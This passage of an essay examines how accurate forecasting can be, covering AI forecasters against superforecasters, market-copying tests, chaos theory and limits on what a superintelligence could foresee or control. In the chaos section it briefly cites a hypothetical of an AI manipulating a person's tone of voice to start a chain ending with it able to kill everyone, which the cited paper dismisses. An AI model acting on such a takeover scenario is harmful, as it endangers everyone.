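All these scores mix forecasts of what a technology will be able to do with forecasts of how it will change people's lives. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared the two kinds of forecast using predictions by Americans. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were on their way to coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Technical expertise improved accuracy little or not at all.

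Arb's data on the science fiction writers show the same difference. Excluding unclear cases, about 73% of Asimov's predictions about what technology could do were right, but only 32% of those about how it would interact with the economy or culture. The figures were 51% and 40% for Clarke, and 41% and 19% for Heinlein. The samples for Asimov and Heinlein are small, but all three writers did better on what technology could do.

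To foresee an effect, a forecaster has to predict both the technology and what people will do with it. Dixon correctly expected phone lines to become much cheaper, and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread, but did not see that they would make the extra lines pointless. Kay gives the example of automated grocery stores, which were technically possible by 1998 but which shoppers didn't want.

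Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, although they badly underestimated what it could do. This is a weak test of foresight, because a forecast of little change is usually right over a year or two. Predicting the year in which large effects would appear would have been a better test. Forecasters did worse on effects that were already changing quickly. They underestimated AI companies' revenue, and most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

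### Bias or unforeseeable progress?

Since 2022, most errors in forecasts of AI's abilities have been in the same direction. Consistent errors, like those of the students who underestimated how long their theses would take, are easier to correct than errors that vary in direction. If AI forecasters have a similar bias, AI progress is more foreseeable than their scores suggest.

Todd thinks he made two such correctable mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that low benchmark scores tend to grow exponentially. If a score of 2% doubles every six months, it reaches 16% after 18 months, but someone who adds two points every six months will predict 8%. Todd says that he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

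At least one forecaster still seems to have underestimated AI progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews predictions from mid-January 2026. By early March, the prediction of how long a software task AI could complete already seemed clearly too conservative.

Counting misses also overstates the evidence for bias, because a single surprise can cause many of them. Suppose the superforecasters' probabilities for the four achievements in the 2022 tournament had been right. If the achievements were independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they had depended on nothing else, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely one, which would still be evidence against the forecasts, but much weaker.

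The direction of the error has also changed over time. Many early predictions of human-level AI proved premature, and Kahn, Wiener and Kurzweil all expected too much of technology in general. Forecasters who learned from those failures to expect slower progress would have done worse on AI after 2022, while those who learned from AI to expect faster progress would have done worse on hydrogen. The accuracy of company leaders is weak evidence of insight because people who are always optimistic about a technology will seem insightful whenever it advances quickly.

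Even so, the recent errors don't show that AI progress is unforeseeable over a year or two. The median survey forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI reviewed were close on most benchmarks, and in the 2022 tournament, simply extending current trends beat the typical forecaster across all subjects. No rule would have had an advantage if the outcomes had been entirely unforeseeable. The case for a correctable bias is much weaker over decades, because nobody has found a correction that worked in one period and kept working in the next.

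### From near-term questions to long-run ones

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people's accuracy on the 38 resolved short-run questions was correlated with their views of the risks by 2100, including the risk of human extinction. The correlations were all close to zero. People who did well on the short-run questions were about as worried about the long run as those who did badly, so short-run accuracy is not a good guide to whose forecasts to trust about the rest of the century.

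This doesn't prove that short-run skill is useless for long-run questions. Thirty-eight questions are few, several of them depended on the same surprise about AI, and nobody knows yet which long-run views are right. In Tetlock's 25-year study, the nuclear specialists kept their lead over non-specialists as the forecast period grew from 10 years to 25, but the question about each country stayed the same. Correctly predicting that AI will pass a math exam next year shows knowledge of benchmarks and trends, but whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 also depends on what people build after that, who controls it and how governments respond.

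The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

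## Are the best human forecasters near the limit of what can be known?

In the IARPA tournament, superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.125 in a question's first week, and nobody knows how much of that error they could have avoided. A far more intelligent forecaster could have removed the part that came from evidence people overlooked or misread, but would hardly have done better if most of the error was irreducible.

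Human scores alone can't establish whether the best human forecasters are near the limit of what can be known. The simplest way to show that they are below it is to find a forecaster that consistently beats them on the same questions. AI systems are the first serious candidates, since they have roughly caught up with the best people in the past year.

### How an AI forecaster works

An AI forecaster is usually a large language model, of the kind behind ChatGPT, plus a program that guides it through its research. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model work on the same question independently. Each searches the news, uses the results to choose its next search, and then gives a probability with its reasons. A single copy is unreliable because it may miss an important article or start from the wrong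 base rate.

Averaging the copies' forecasts helps a great deal. When Alur and colleagues had another copy read all the forecasts and choose a final number, the result was less accurate than the plain average because that copy gave too much weight to outlying forecasts. They did better with a supervisor that looked for disagreements between the copies and ran more searches to resolve them. A last step moves the answer away from 50%, as the Good Judgment Project's method did, but here the reason is that the models' forecasts are too cautious. A forecast may be 60% when the evidence supports 85%.

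Other developers do less. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that xAI gave its Grok model web search and a way to run code, then averaged eight forecasts. The startup Cassi left out the final correction because it found that newer models were already well calibrated.

The AI systems' main advantage over people is how much they can read. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, writes in Telling the Future (2026) that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The systems are also cheap to use. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8,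 and produced an estimate of 7%, citing 212 sources. Preseen's system estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5–10%.

Developers can have a model practice forecasting past events as often as they like by giving it only the news from before each event. People can't do this with events whose outcomes they remember. But Alur and colleagues found it surprisingly hard to keep later information from leaking in, so forecasts of future events are much better evidence of skill.

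### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which the institute generates from regularly updated data such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are *market questions*, which it takes from prediction markets and forecasting websites.

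Dataset questions suit machines, since they reward looking up long series of numbers and calculating base rates. Market questions more often concern one-off events. (Not always, though. One asked whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.)

Superforecasters answered only one round, in July 2024, and the newest models have answered none of the same questions, so the benchmark has to adjust for question difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. Suppose Fay scores 0.10 on questions where the market scored 0.12, and Gus scores 0.08 on questions where it scored 0.07. Gus has the better (lower) raw score, but Fay ranks higher because her adjusted score is −0.02 and his is +0.01.

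In early 2026 the superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points, and Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would catch up in November. It seems to have caught up sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. If the best of them, Cassi's system, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck alone would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

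Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that the humans in the comparison had worked largely alone, had hardly updated their forecasts and had stopped two years earlier, while the machines kept improving. The objection about working alone has some merit, since teams did better than individuals in the IARPA tournament. But the benchmark uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, which captures part of the benefit of a team. The institute itself warns that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned to collect new forecasts in the fall of 2026.

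### Copying the market

Good Judgment also objects that an AI system might be copying the prices it sees, which would earn it a good score when those prices are accurate, even if it knew nothing else about the question. ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price with each market question, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) worked out how good. The table uses ForecastBench's public scale, on which perfect forecasts score 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

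| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024 forecasts) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The test models were almost useless without the market price, and when they were given it, they were less accurate than the price itself. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was clearly more accurate once he allowed for the chance that some would do well by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

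Both are well above the copying line, so copying market prices doesn't explain Cassi's result. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some mentioned them in their reasoning. On the 57 market questions from their round that have resolved, they scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, although the market's score uses prices from ten days after the ones they saw.

If superforecasters can improve on a market price, the price didn't reflect everything people could have known. Similarly, Alur and colleagues found that their system was slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 questions from a busy prediction market, but an average of the two was more accurate than the market alone. However, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) found that leading models added almost nothing to the price, while the superforecasters added much more.

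### Bots against professionals

Every few months, the forecasting website Metaculus holds the Metaculus Cup, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions. The bots highlighted in *AI forecasting in 2026* finished 37th in the summer of 2025 and 23rd that fall, each time among more than 500 entrants. Preseen's system came third in the spring of 2026. On September 5 an AI won the summer Cup, and others took second and fifth place. Metaculus users had predicted a 15% chance that a bot would win.

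Jeffrey Liang built the winning entry alone, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to the Hindustan Times. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. His win may mean that good AI forecasting no longer takes much special effort, or that luck matters a lot in a contest with only about 50 questions. Only two of the humans in the spring top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer. The human entrants also may not be the world's best forecasters.

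Metaculus runs a stricter comparison between ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, and a team of the ten best bots. It picks the bots by their scores on other questions and hides the professionals' forecasts from them. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. If the bots gave probability *b* to what actually happened and the professionals gave it *p*, the bots' score on that question is

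100 × ln(*b*/*p*).

The score is zero if the teams gave the same probability and negative if the professionals gave a higher one. The averages come from Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on December 1, 2026.

| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
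| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 by giving 57% to an outcome to which the professionals gave 70%, and −0.26 by giving it 69.8%. The professionals were therefore still ahead in the summer, but by too little to show which team is better. Four of the ten professionals did beat every individual bot.

Many skilled forecasters now use AI for their research, so comparisons between people and machines don't fully separate the two. When a professional reads an AI system's analysis before answering, the result may reflect the skill of both. Human forecasters without such help might already be behind AI systems.

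### Where AI forecasters are weaker

All these tests use questions that resolve within months and ask whether something will happen. Decision-makers often want to know what will happen *if* they do something. In November 2026, Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute had told him that about a year earlier they found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. They thought the systems had improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

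Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what causes what. A bad economy could make a Democratic victory more likely and also continue after it, so crashes could follow Democratic victories even if the victories didn't cause them. No one can rerun an election to check. The researchers are therefore testing AI systems on Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and play on.

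AI forecasts several years ahead are almost untested, because capable AI forecasters have not existed for long enough. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the British startup Mantic, thinks human judgment is still better at that range. Like superforecasters, AI systems have also tended to underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI did solve one.

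AI systems also have simpler faults. De Neufville mentions web pages they can't open, mistakes in applying probability, overconfidence and missed connections. He concludes that AI systems are not close to their limit, because some of these faults should be easy to fix. That is a fair point about AI, but it doesn't show how far the best human forecasters are from the limit, since people can already do such things as open these web pages.

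### The case for a low ceiling

*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), a study of sports and films, suggests that there may be little accuracy left to gain. It compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models, measuring accuracy by the *root mean squared error* (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Someone who misses the margins of three football games by 5, 10 and 15 points has an RMSE of about 10.8 points. For yes-or-no forecasts, the RMSE is the square root of the Brier score.

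Their simplest model for American football gave the home team a 58% chance in every game, because home teams win 58% of the time. A better model also used each team's record over its last 16 games. It subtracted the visitors' share of wins from the home team's and added half the result to 0.58. If the home team had won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors 8, the model gave the home team a chance of 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.50)/2, or about 70%.

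| Method | RMSE for the winning margin |
|---|---|
| Home advantage only | 14.5 points |
| Home advantage and recent records | 13.7 points |
| Betting markets | 13.3 points |

Gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on football in 2008, yet the market's error was only 3% smaller than that of a model simple enough to calculate by hand. In baseball, where enthusiasts collect a lot of data, the market and the equivalent model had the same root-mean-square error to two decimal places.

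Goel and colleagues compared forecasts of opening-weekend takings for 97 films. A market was 6% better than a model that used only the number of screens and the number of web searches, with errors measured on a logarithmic scale because takings vary so widely. The market was typically wrong by a factor of 1.9, the model by a factor of 2.0, and a forecast of the average for every film by a factor of 6.7. A model using two easily found numbers therefore removed most of the error, and the market's traders removed only a little more.

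The computer scientist Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, returned to the subject in July 2026 in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. Alexander summarizes him as arguing that simple models may already be close to the best possible and that the remaining uncertainty can't be reduced. AI forecasters would then level off at about the human level or slightly above.

To check whether the football market had missed anything obvious, Reeves and his coauthors combined its predictions with information about which teams were playing. The error stayed at 13.3 points. But a small gap between two methods is weak evidence that a third can't do much better. In the IARPA tournament, untrained people working alone did only a little better than even odds in a question's first week. Superforecasters had little more than half as much error on the same questions, so the untrained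 people's results didn't mean that world events were nearly unpredictable.

### Alexander's reply

In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), Alexander replied to Reeves that sports leagues deliberately make results uncertain. Salary caps and drafts keep teams evenly matched because few people would watch a sport with predictable results. He also thinks the 3% figure understates the market's achievement. Learning the teams' records cut the error by 0.8 points, and the market cut it by another 0.4, half as much as the records did.

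Goel and colleagues had anticipated the objection about evenly matched teams and looked separately at games between a team that had won most of its recent games and one that had lost most of them. On these games, the better of their two markets had an error of 13.0 points and the model based on records had an error of 13.5, so the market's advantage was still small. The objection also doesn't apply to films, which aren't designed to be unpredictable. But Goel (2010) allowed in *Prediction Without Markets*, a summary of the study, that markets might have a larger advantage in other fields.

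Geopolitics may be one of those fields. Alexander calculates that sports markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professionals beat it by 0.13 on mostly geopolitical questions, so the professionals removed about three times as much uncertainty.

Part of that difference comes from the baseline. If about 30% of the Metaculus questions resolved "Yes", someone who always answered 30% would score 0.21 instead of 0.25, which accounts for 0.04 of the 0.13. The remaining 0.09 is well over twice the improvement sports markets achieve, so Reeves's percentages don't apply to world events. But the comparison shows only how much uncertainty the professionals have removed, not whether they could remove more.

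Alexander estimates this with three analogies, which he calls anchors. He places forecasters on a scale where the average person scores 0, Metaculus professionals 35 and perfect foresight 100. For each possible ceiling, he then asks what probability an AI at that level would give, on average, to an event that will happen but that a prediction market puts at 50%. The last column adds the Brier score that a well-calibrated forecaster with that average would get on questions the market puts at 50%, where the market scores 0.25.

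| The best possible AI improves on the best humans as much as... | Ceiling | Average confidence in events that happen | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| prediction markets improved on simple models | 56 | 54% | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety, a team of star forecasters, improved on ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% | 0.22 |
| chess programs improved on human champions | 85 | 62% | 0.19 |

Even at the highest ceiling, most of the uncertainty remains on questions where the market is evenly divided. Alexander still finds these gains exciting, because he usually consults a market to learn whether a chance is nearer 55% or 75%. He also expects a better forecaster to be better at noticing dangers that nobody has asked about, an ability that none of these scores measure.

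The anchors are guesses rather than measurements. Alexander says he estimated some positions on the scale with rough arithmetic, partly with the help of AI, and that Samotsvety's published record may overstate its skill. The chess anchor is the weakest. A chess position contains everything a player needs to find the best move, so when machines beat human champions, we learn that the champions reasoned imperfectly. We can't learn from this how much of an election depends on events that no one could have known about beforehand.

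Alexander puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best humans at about 70%. He suggests that the limit on accuracy may be especially high for some questions, such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, because someone who fully understood AI and economics might know nearly everything relevant. That seems too optimistic, because the answer also depends on laws that nobody has drafted and on choices by people who, like the builders of Kent's airfield, have not made up their minds.

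### Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan took the opposite side in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argued that chess is unusual, and that in many other fields, including forecasting, people are already close to the limit set by chance. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans worked in teams and had simple automated tools.

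As of December 2026, nobody has shown them to be wrong. Their prediction allows for AI to equal trained humans, and the ForecastBench results look more like a tie than an AI victory. In the Metaculus comparison, which does use a team of trained people, the humans were slightly ahead. The AI victory in the Metaculus Cup was over individuals, on questions ranging from the price of oil to a hantavirus outbreak.

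But these results don't support their explanation either. When an AI first matches the best human forecasters, its results don't show whether it will surpass them or stop improving. Kapoor and Narayanan also didn't say how large a lead would count as "meaningful", so both sides could claim to have been right if AI ends up at the lowest of Alexander's three ceilings.

Large trading profits don't settle the question either. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, which strongly suggests that many prices there were wrong. But much of his advantage may have come from speed, since a machine can check hundreds of markets a week for mistakes that a good human forecaster would also have spotted. His success also made the news, while traders who lost similar stakes went unreported.

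### What a plateau would look like

The clearest evidence that the best human forecasters are not near the limit would be a bot team that beat the professional team by a wide margin, season after season, on questions about world politics. Evidence that they are near it would take longer to collect, because AI forecasters would have to stay level with the professionals for several seasons while the underlying models kept improving at other tasks. Alexander wrote in July 2026 that the answer should start to become clear within a year and be decisive after two.

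Small improvements will be hard to detect. The spring comparison analyzed in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) had 99 questions and a margin of error of about ±3.6 points. Reducing that margin to one point would take around 1,300 questions. Changes in the mix of questions could also hide an improvement or create the appearance of one.

Forecasting scores might plateau for reasons other than chance. AI forecasters learn from text that people wrote, read the same news and often see the same market prices, so they may all stop improving for the same reason. In the Fragile Families Challenge, very different models made similar mistakes, yet interviews later revealed circumstances that a better survey could have recorded. New kinds of information might therefore improve forecasts, and Mantic already gives its system specialized data from behind paywalls. If neither new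 data nor combining independent systems improved scores, the case for irreducible uncertainty would be much stronger.

The limit might still differ greatly between subjects, because it depends on how events unfold as well as on who is forecasting them. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic, but nobody has found an equivalent limit for elections or wars.

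## Do chaos and complexity limit what any intelligence can foresee?

Forecasters can't predict the weather much more than two weeks ahead because the atmosphere is *chaotic*, which means small differences in its present state soon grow into large ones. A chaotic system can obey exact laws and still be unpredictable, because nobody can measure its present state exactly. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues that this would limit a superintelligence as much as it limits us.

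### How small errors grow

Heninger (2023) explains chaos with a simplified game of pinball, in which a ball rolls without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm and is 5 cm from the next. If two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance apart, they hit the curved disk at slightly different angles and bounce off in slightly different directions, so the gap between them widens on the way to the next disk. With these dimensions, the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

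If each bounce multiplies an error by five, an error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ meters) grows to 10⁻¹⁰ × 5¹² meters after 12 bounces, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the next disk in the middle might miss it. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from doing much better, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain.

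The general formula for how far ahead one can predict a chaotic system is

horizon ≈ (1/λ) × ln(tolerated error / initial error),

where λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, is the rate at which errors grow. For the pinball, λ is ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce. Suppose a player can place the ball to within 0.1 mm and can tolerate an error of 2 cm. The ratio of the two is 200, and ln 200 is about 5.3, so the horizon is 5.3/1.61, or 3.3 bounces. If she could place the ball a million times more precisely, to within an atom's width, her horizon would still be only 11.9 bounces.

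Each tenfold gain in precision extends the forecast by the same 1.4 bounces. Once the player can do the geometry, better reasoning doesn't extend it further, because she lacks information about where the ball started.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the two-week limit on weather forecasting to a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues. Errors doubled every five days in that study's early computer model of the atmosphere. People usually credit the limit to the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who made the "butterfly effect" famous.

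In 1969, Lorenz suggested that better measurements might not extend the limit of forecasting very far. Errors in small features, such as a single cloud, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as a storm system, and then spread to the large ones. As a made-up example, suppose that measuring the weather on the scale of countries allows forecasts eight days ahead, measuring on the scale of cities adds four days, and measuring on the scale of streets adds two. If the gains keep halving, the total will never exceed 16 days, however fine the measurements become.

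Later simulations gave similar or slightly higher limits. A 2019 study found that cutting measurement errors to a tenth of today's level would extend useful weather forecasts to about 15 days between the tropics and the polar regions. Other studies put the limit at about 17 days there and more than 20 days in the tropics.

Vonich and Hakim think the true limit may be much longer. They used GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from past weather records rather than from the equations of physics. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. The final adjustments were about as small as ordinary measurement errors, yet they reduced the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average. When they ran 61 forecasts with more precise arithmetic, the forecasts stayed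 useful for 27.5 days and kept some skill for 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Vonich and Hakim used the weather that followed to choose the starting conditions. GraphCast is chaotic, so small adjustments to those conditions can greatly change its forecasts, and some of the adjustments may have made up for faults in the model rather than errors in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to a different AI model, its four-day error fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

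Vonich and Hakim accept that some of the improvement is specific to GraphCast. But they argue that if small, fast-growing errors ruined every forecast after two weeks, no starting conditions should have worked for a month. That is a reasonable argument for doubting the two-week figure, but it doesn't give forecasters a way to find the right starting conditions in advance. And if the limit were a month, forecasters still couldn't predict the weather beyond that.

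### Hurricane forecasts and a premature ceiling

Weather forecasts have improved greatly within the two-week limit. Errors in predicting where tropical storms will go have fallen by about 75% in a generation, according to a summary of an essay by two specialists at the US National Hurricane Center. National Geographic reported in 2020 that five-day track forecasts had become as accurate as three-day forecasts were in 2001.

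Landsea and Cangialosi (2018), in *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?*, noted that improvements in track forecasts had slowed and perhaps stopped. Zhou and Toth (2022), in *TC track prediction revisited*, looked at the same record and concluded that the prospects for better forecasts remained good.

Results from AI models have since supported the optimists. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that its model's three-day forecasts are as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, a gain that would normally take about a decade. By September 6, 2026, the model's five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% better than the hurricane center's official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would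 head toward Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly predicted that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle (KJZZ, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, 2026). Meares's *How we're using AI to help track and predict cyclones* (2025) recounts that one specialist, who had written that track forecasting might have reached its limits, called the model potentially revolutionary when its developers showed it to him.

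The gain seems to have come mostly from making better use of data, not from measuring the atmosphere more precisely. The model works with data on a 28-kilometer grid, much coarser than traditional models need to predict a storm's strength, and its developers don't fully understand why that is enough. So human forecasts stopped improving at least partly because of their methods. But an extra day of warning at a range of three days is well inside the two-week limit, so it isn't evidence that the limit has moved.

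### What chaos rules out and what it leaves

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, consider a mind with unlimited intelligence, computing power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that it could not predict a chaotic system beyond the system's prediction horizon, because it would lack the same information about the present that we lack. This challenges the common assumption that such a mind would far outperform humans at almost everything.

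AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Most people can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence could not play it better. Chess left plenty of room to improve on human play, and machines now play it better than people do. No one can plan several bounces ahead in pinball. The paper also dismisses stories in which an AI says something that subtly changes your tone of voice in your next conversation, setting off a chain of events that ends with the AI able to kill everyone. Such a plan would depend on something chaotic somewhere along the chain.

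Chaos mainly limits the prediction of details. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on July 14 next year, but past Julys give a good estimate of the chance. Average weather can also be predicted further ahead than the weather on a single day. *Sub-seasonal forecasting with a large ensemble of deep-learning weather prediction models* (2021) found modest skill in forecasts of average weather over one or two weeks, made four to six weeks ahead. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019) explains that climate scientists can predict trends over decades because these depend on slow changes in the ocean, land and ice.

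In some systems, even the odds are hard to predict. A chaotic system may have several patterns of behavior, each with its own averages, and tiny differences may determine which pattern it settles into or when it switches. Past averages then help only while the current pattern lasts. A superintelligence might recognize patterns that people have missed, but it could not predict details that depend on disturbances too small to measure.

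### Are human affairs chaotic or only complex?

Parts of the brain can be chaotic. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers showed flashes of light to salamander and human retinas. Below nine flashes a second, the nerve cells responded to every flash in the same way. Above nine, their response repeated only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic. Recordings of the whole brain's electrical activity look chaotic during epileptic seizures, but researchers disagree about whether normal activity is chaotic or merely noisy.

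AI Impacts estimates that where the brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within about a second. Some human behavior is still predictable because habits and appointments correct small disturbances before they can grow. A stray thought on the way to work, for example, rarely stops anyone from getting there. The phone study discussed earlier put the limit on predicting people's hourly locations at about 93%.

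Chaos is much harder to establish in whole societies than in weather, because researchers can run a weather model twice from almost the same starting point and measure how fast the runs diverge, but they can't rerun a society. Traffic can flow chaotically, and some studies have found signs of chaos in financial markets. AI Impacts is skeptical of the market studies, because chaos and noise look alike in a system with so many variables. Traders would also exploit any pattern they found until it disappeared.

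Falling accuracy over time doesn't prove chaos either. In the simple model of persistence described earlier, forecasts get worse for decades even though small errors don't grow.

In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked what the 20th century would have been like if the three fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. A slight movement could have changed which sperm reached each egg first, and with it the child's sex. The thought experiment suggests that history is very sensitive to small events, and makes it plausible that nobody in 1880 could have foreseen the wars and famines of the next century in any detail. It doesn't show that everything about the century was equally sensitive, since electricity, for instance, would probably have spread anyway.

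Kahneman and Klein called long-term political forecasting "simply impossible" because the experts in Tetlock's first large study had done no better than newspaper readers. The nuclear specialists' success over 25 years, described earlier, is evidence against their claim, though that evidence comes from only three countries.

"Complex" is therefore a safer description of human affairs than "chaotic". Forecasting them is hard because societies have many interacting parts and poor records, and because people change their behavior when they learn what others expect of them. But no one has measured a λ for politics, so we can't use the formula to calculate how far ahead a superintelligence could see.

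### Lawrence and Sotala on the value of intelligence

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued in 2016 that accumulating uncertainty limits how useful intelligence can be. Every forecast uses a simplified model of the world, so errors from the simplifications add to errors in the data, and both grow the further ahead one looks. Reducing them takes exponentially more computation. Lawrence wrote that beyond some point things become "too misty to compute any more". Since good decisions depend on predictions, he concluded that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be, much as there is a limit to how precisely a machine tool can cut.

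In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala (2016) accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. He cites research by Klein suggesting that people can usually keep track of only about three causes when they imagine how events will unfold. For example, one professor used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to forecast how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. He did fairly well, but he overestimated how quickly unemployment would rise because he had not expected the government to be so reluctant to close unproductive factories. An AI could include many more causes and correct its model after each mistake.

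Sotala also argues that how predictable a subject is depends partly on who is studying it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had good theories. Even when nobody foresees a shock, a better forecaster may be better at predicting its consequences.

Lawrence is right that each further gain takes more resources, but he doesn't show where the gains stop being worthwhile, and hurricane forecasts improved sharply about seven years after two experts had asked whether they were reaching their limit. Sotala's evidence that people can consider only a few causes at once shows that they reason imperfectly, but it doesn't show that better reasoning would remove much of the uncertainty. The same question remains unsettled for the best human forecasters.

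The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make the related argument that intelligence matters less for long-term goals than for short-term ones. They point to Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose jobs involve planning further ahead. They conclude that people using specialized AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely, though it agrees that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence. Leaders may need other qualities, such as charisma, and many things that people do badly are not inherently unpredictable.

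*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments like Heninger's, if sound, would also show that humans can't plan, which they obviously can. It argues that chaos could keep a superintelligence near our level only if people had already found nearly all the regularities worth using, in which case humans couldn't make much more progress either.

### Control without prediction

Sotala's most important reply to Lawrence is that an AI would not need a master plan. Chess experts can't work out the whole game from the first move, but they win by responding better as it develops. Heninger's argument is weakest on this point. Professional pinball players are a counterexample to his claim that people who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. As he acknowledges, they catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns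 it to them, so it rarely goes near the chaotic part of the board. In the online discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a reviewer quotes the writer Gwern as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, and that fatigue is their main limit.

Constant correction can make long forecasts unnecessary. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without forecasting the weather, because it measures the temperature and turns on the heating when the room gets too cold. Engineers call this *feedback*. Suppose the pinball player could nudge the ball after every bounce and bring its error back to 0.1 mm. The error would grow to roughly 0.5 mm before each nudge, and she could keep the ball between the disks for as long as she liked. Without the nudges, she would lose track of it after three or four bounces.

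Fast correction can also make up for poor foresight. In experimental fusion reactors, the hot gas would escape within milliseconds without control, but fairly simple control systems can hold it in place because they react quickly.

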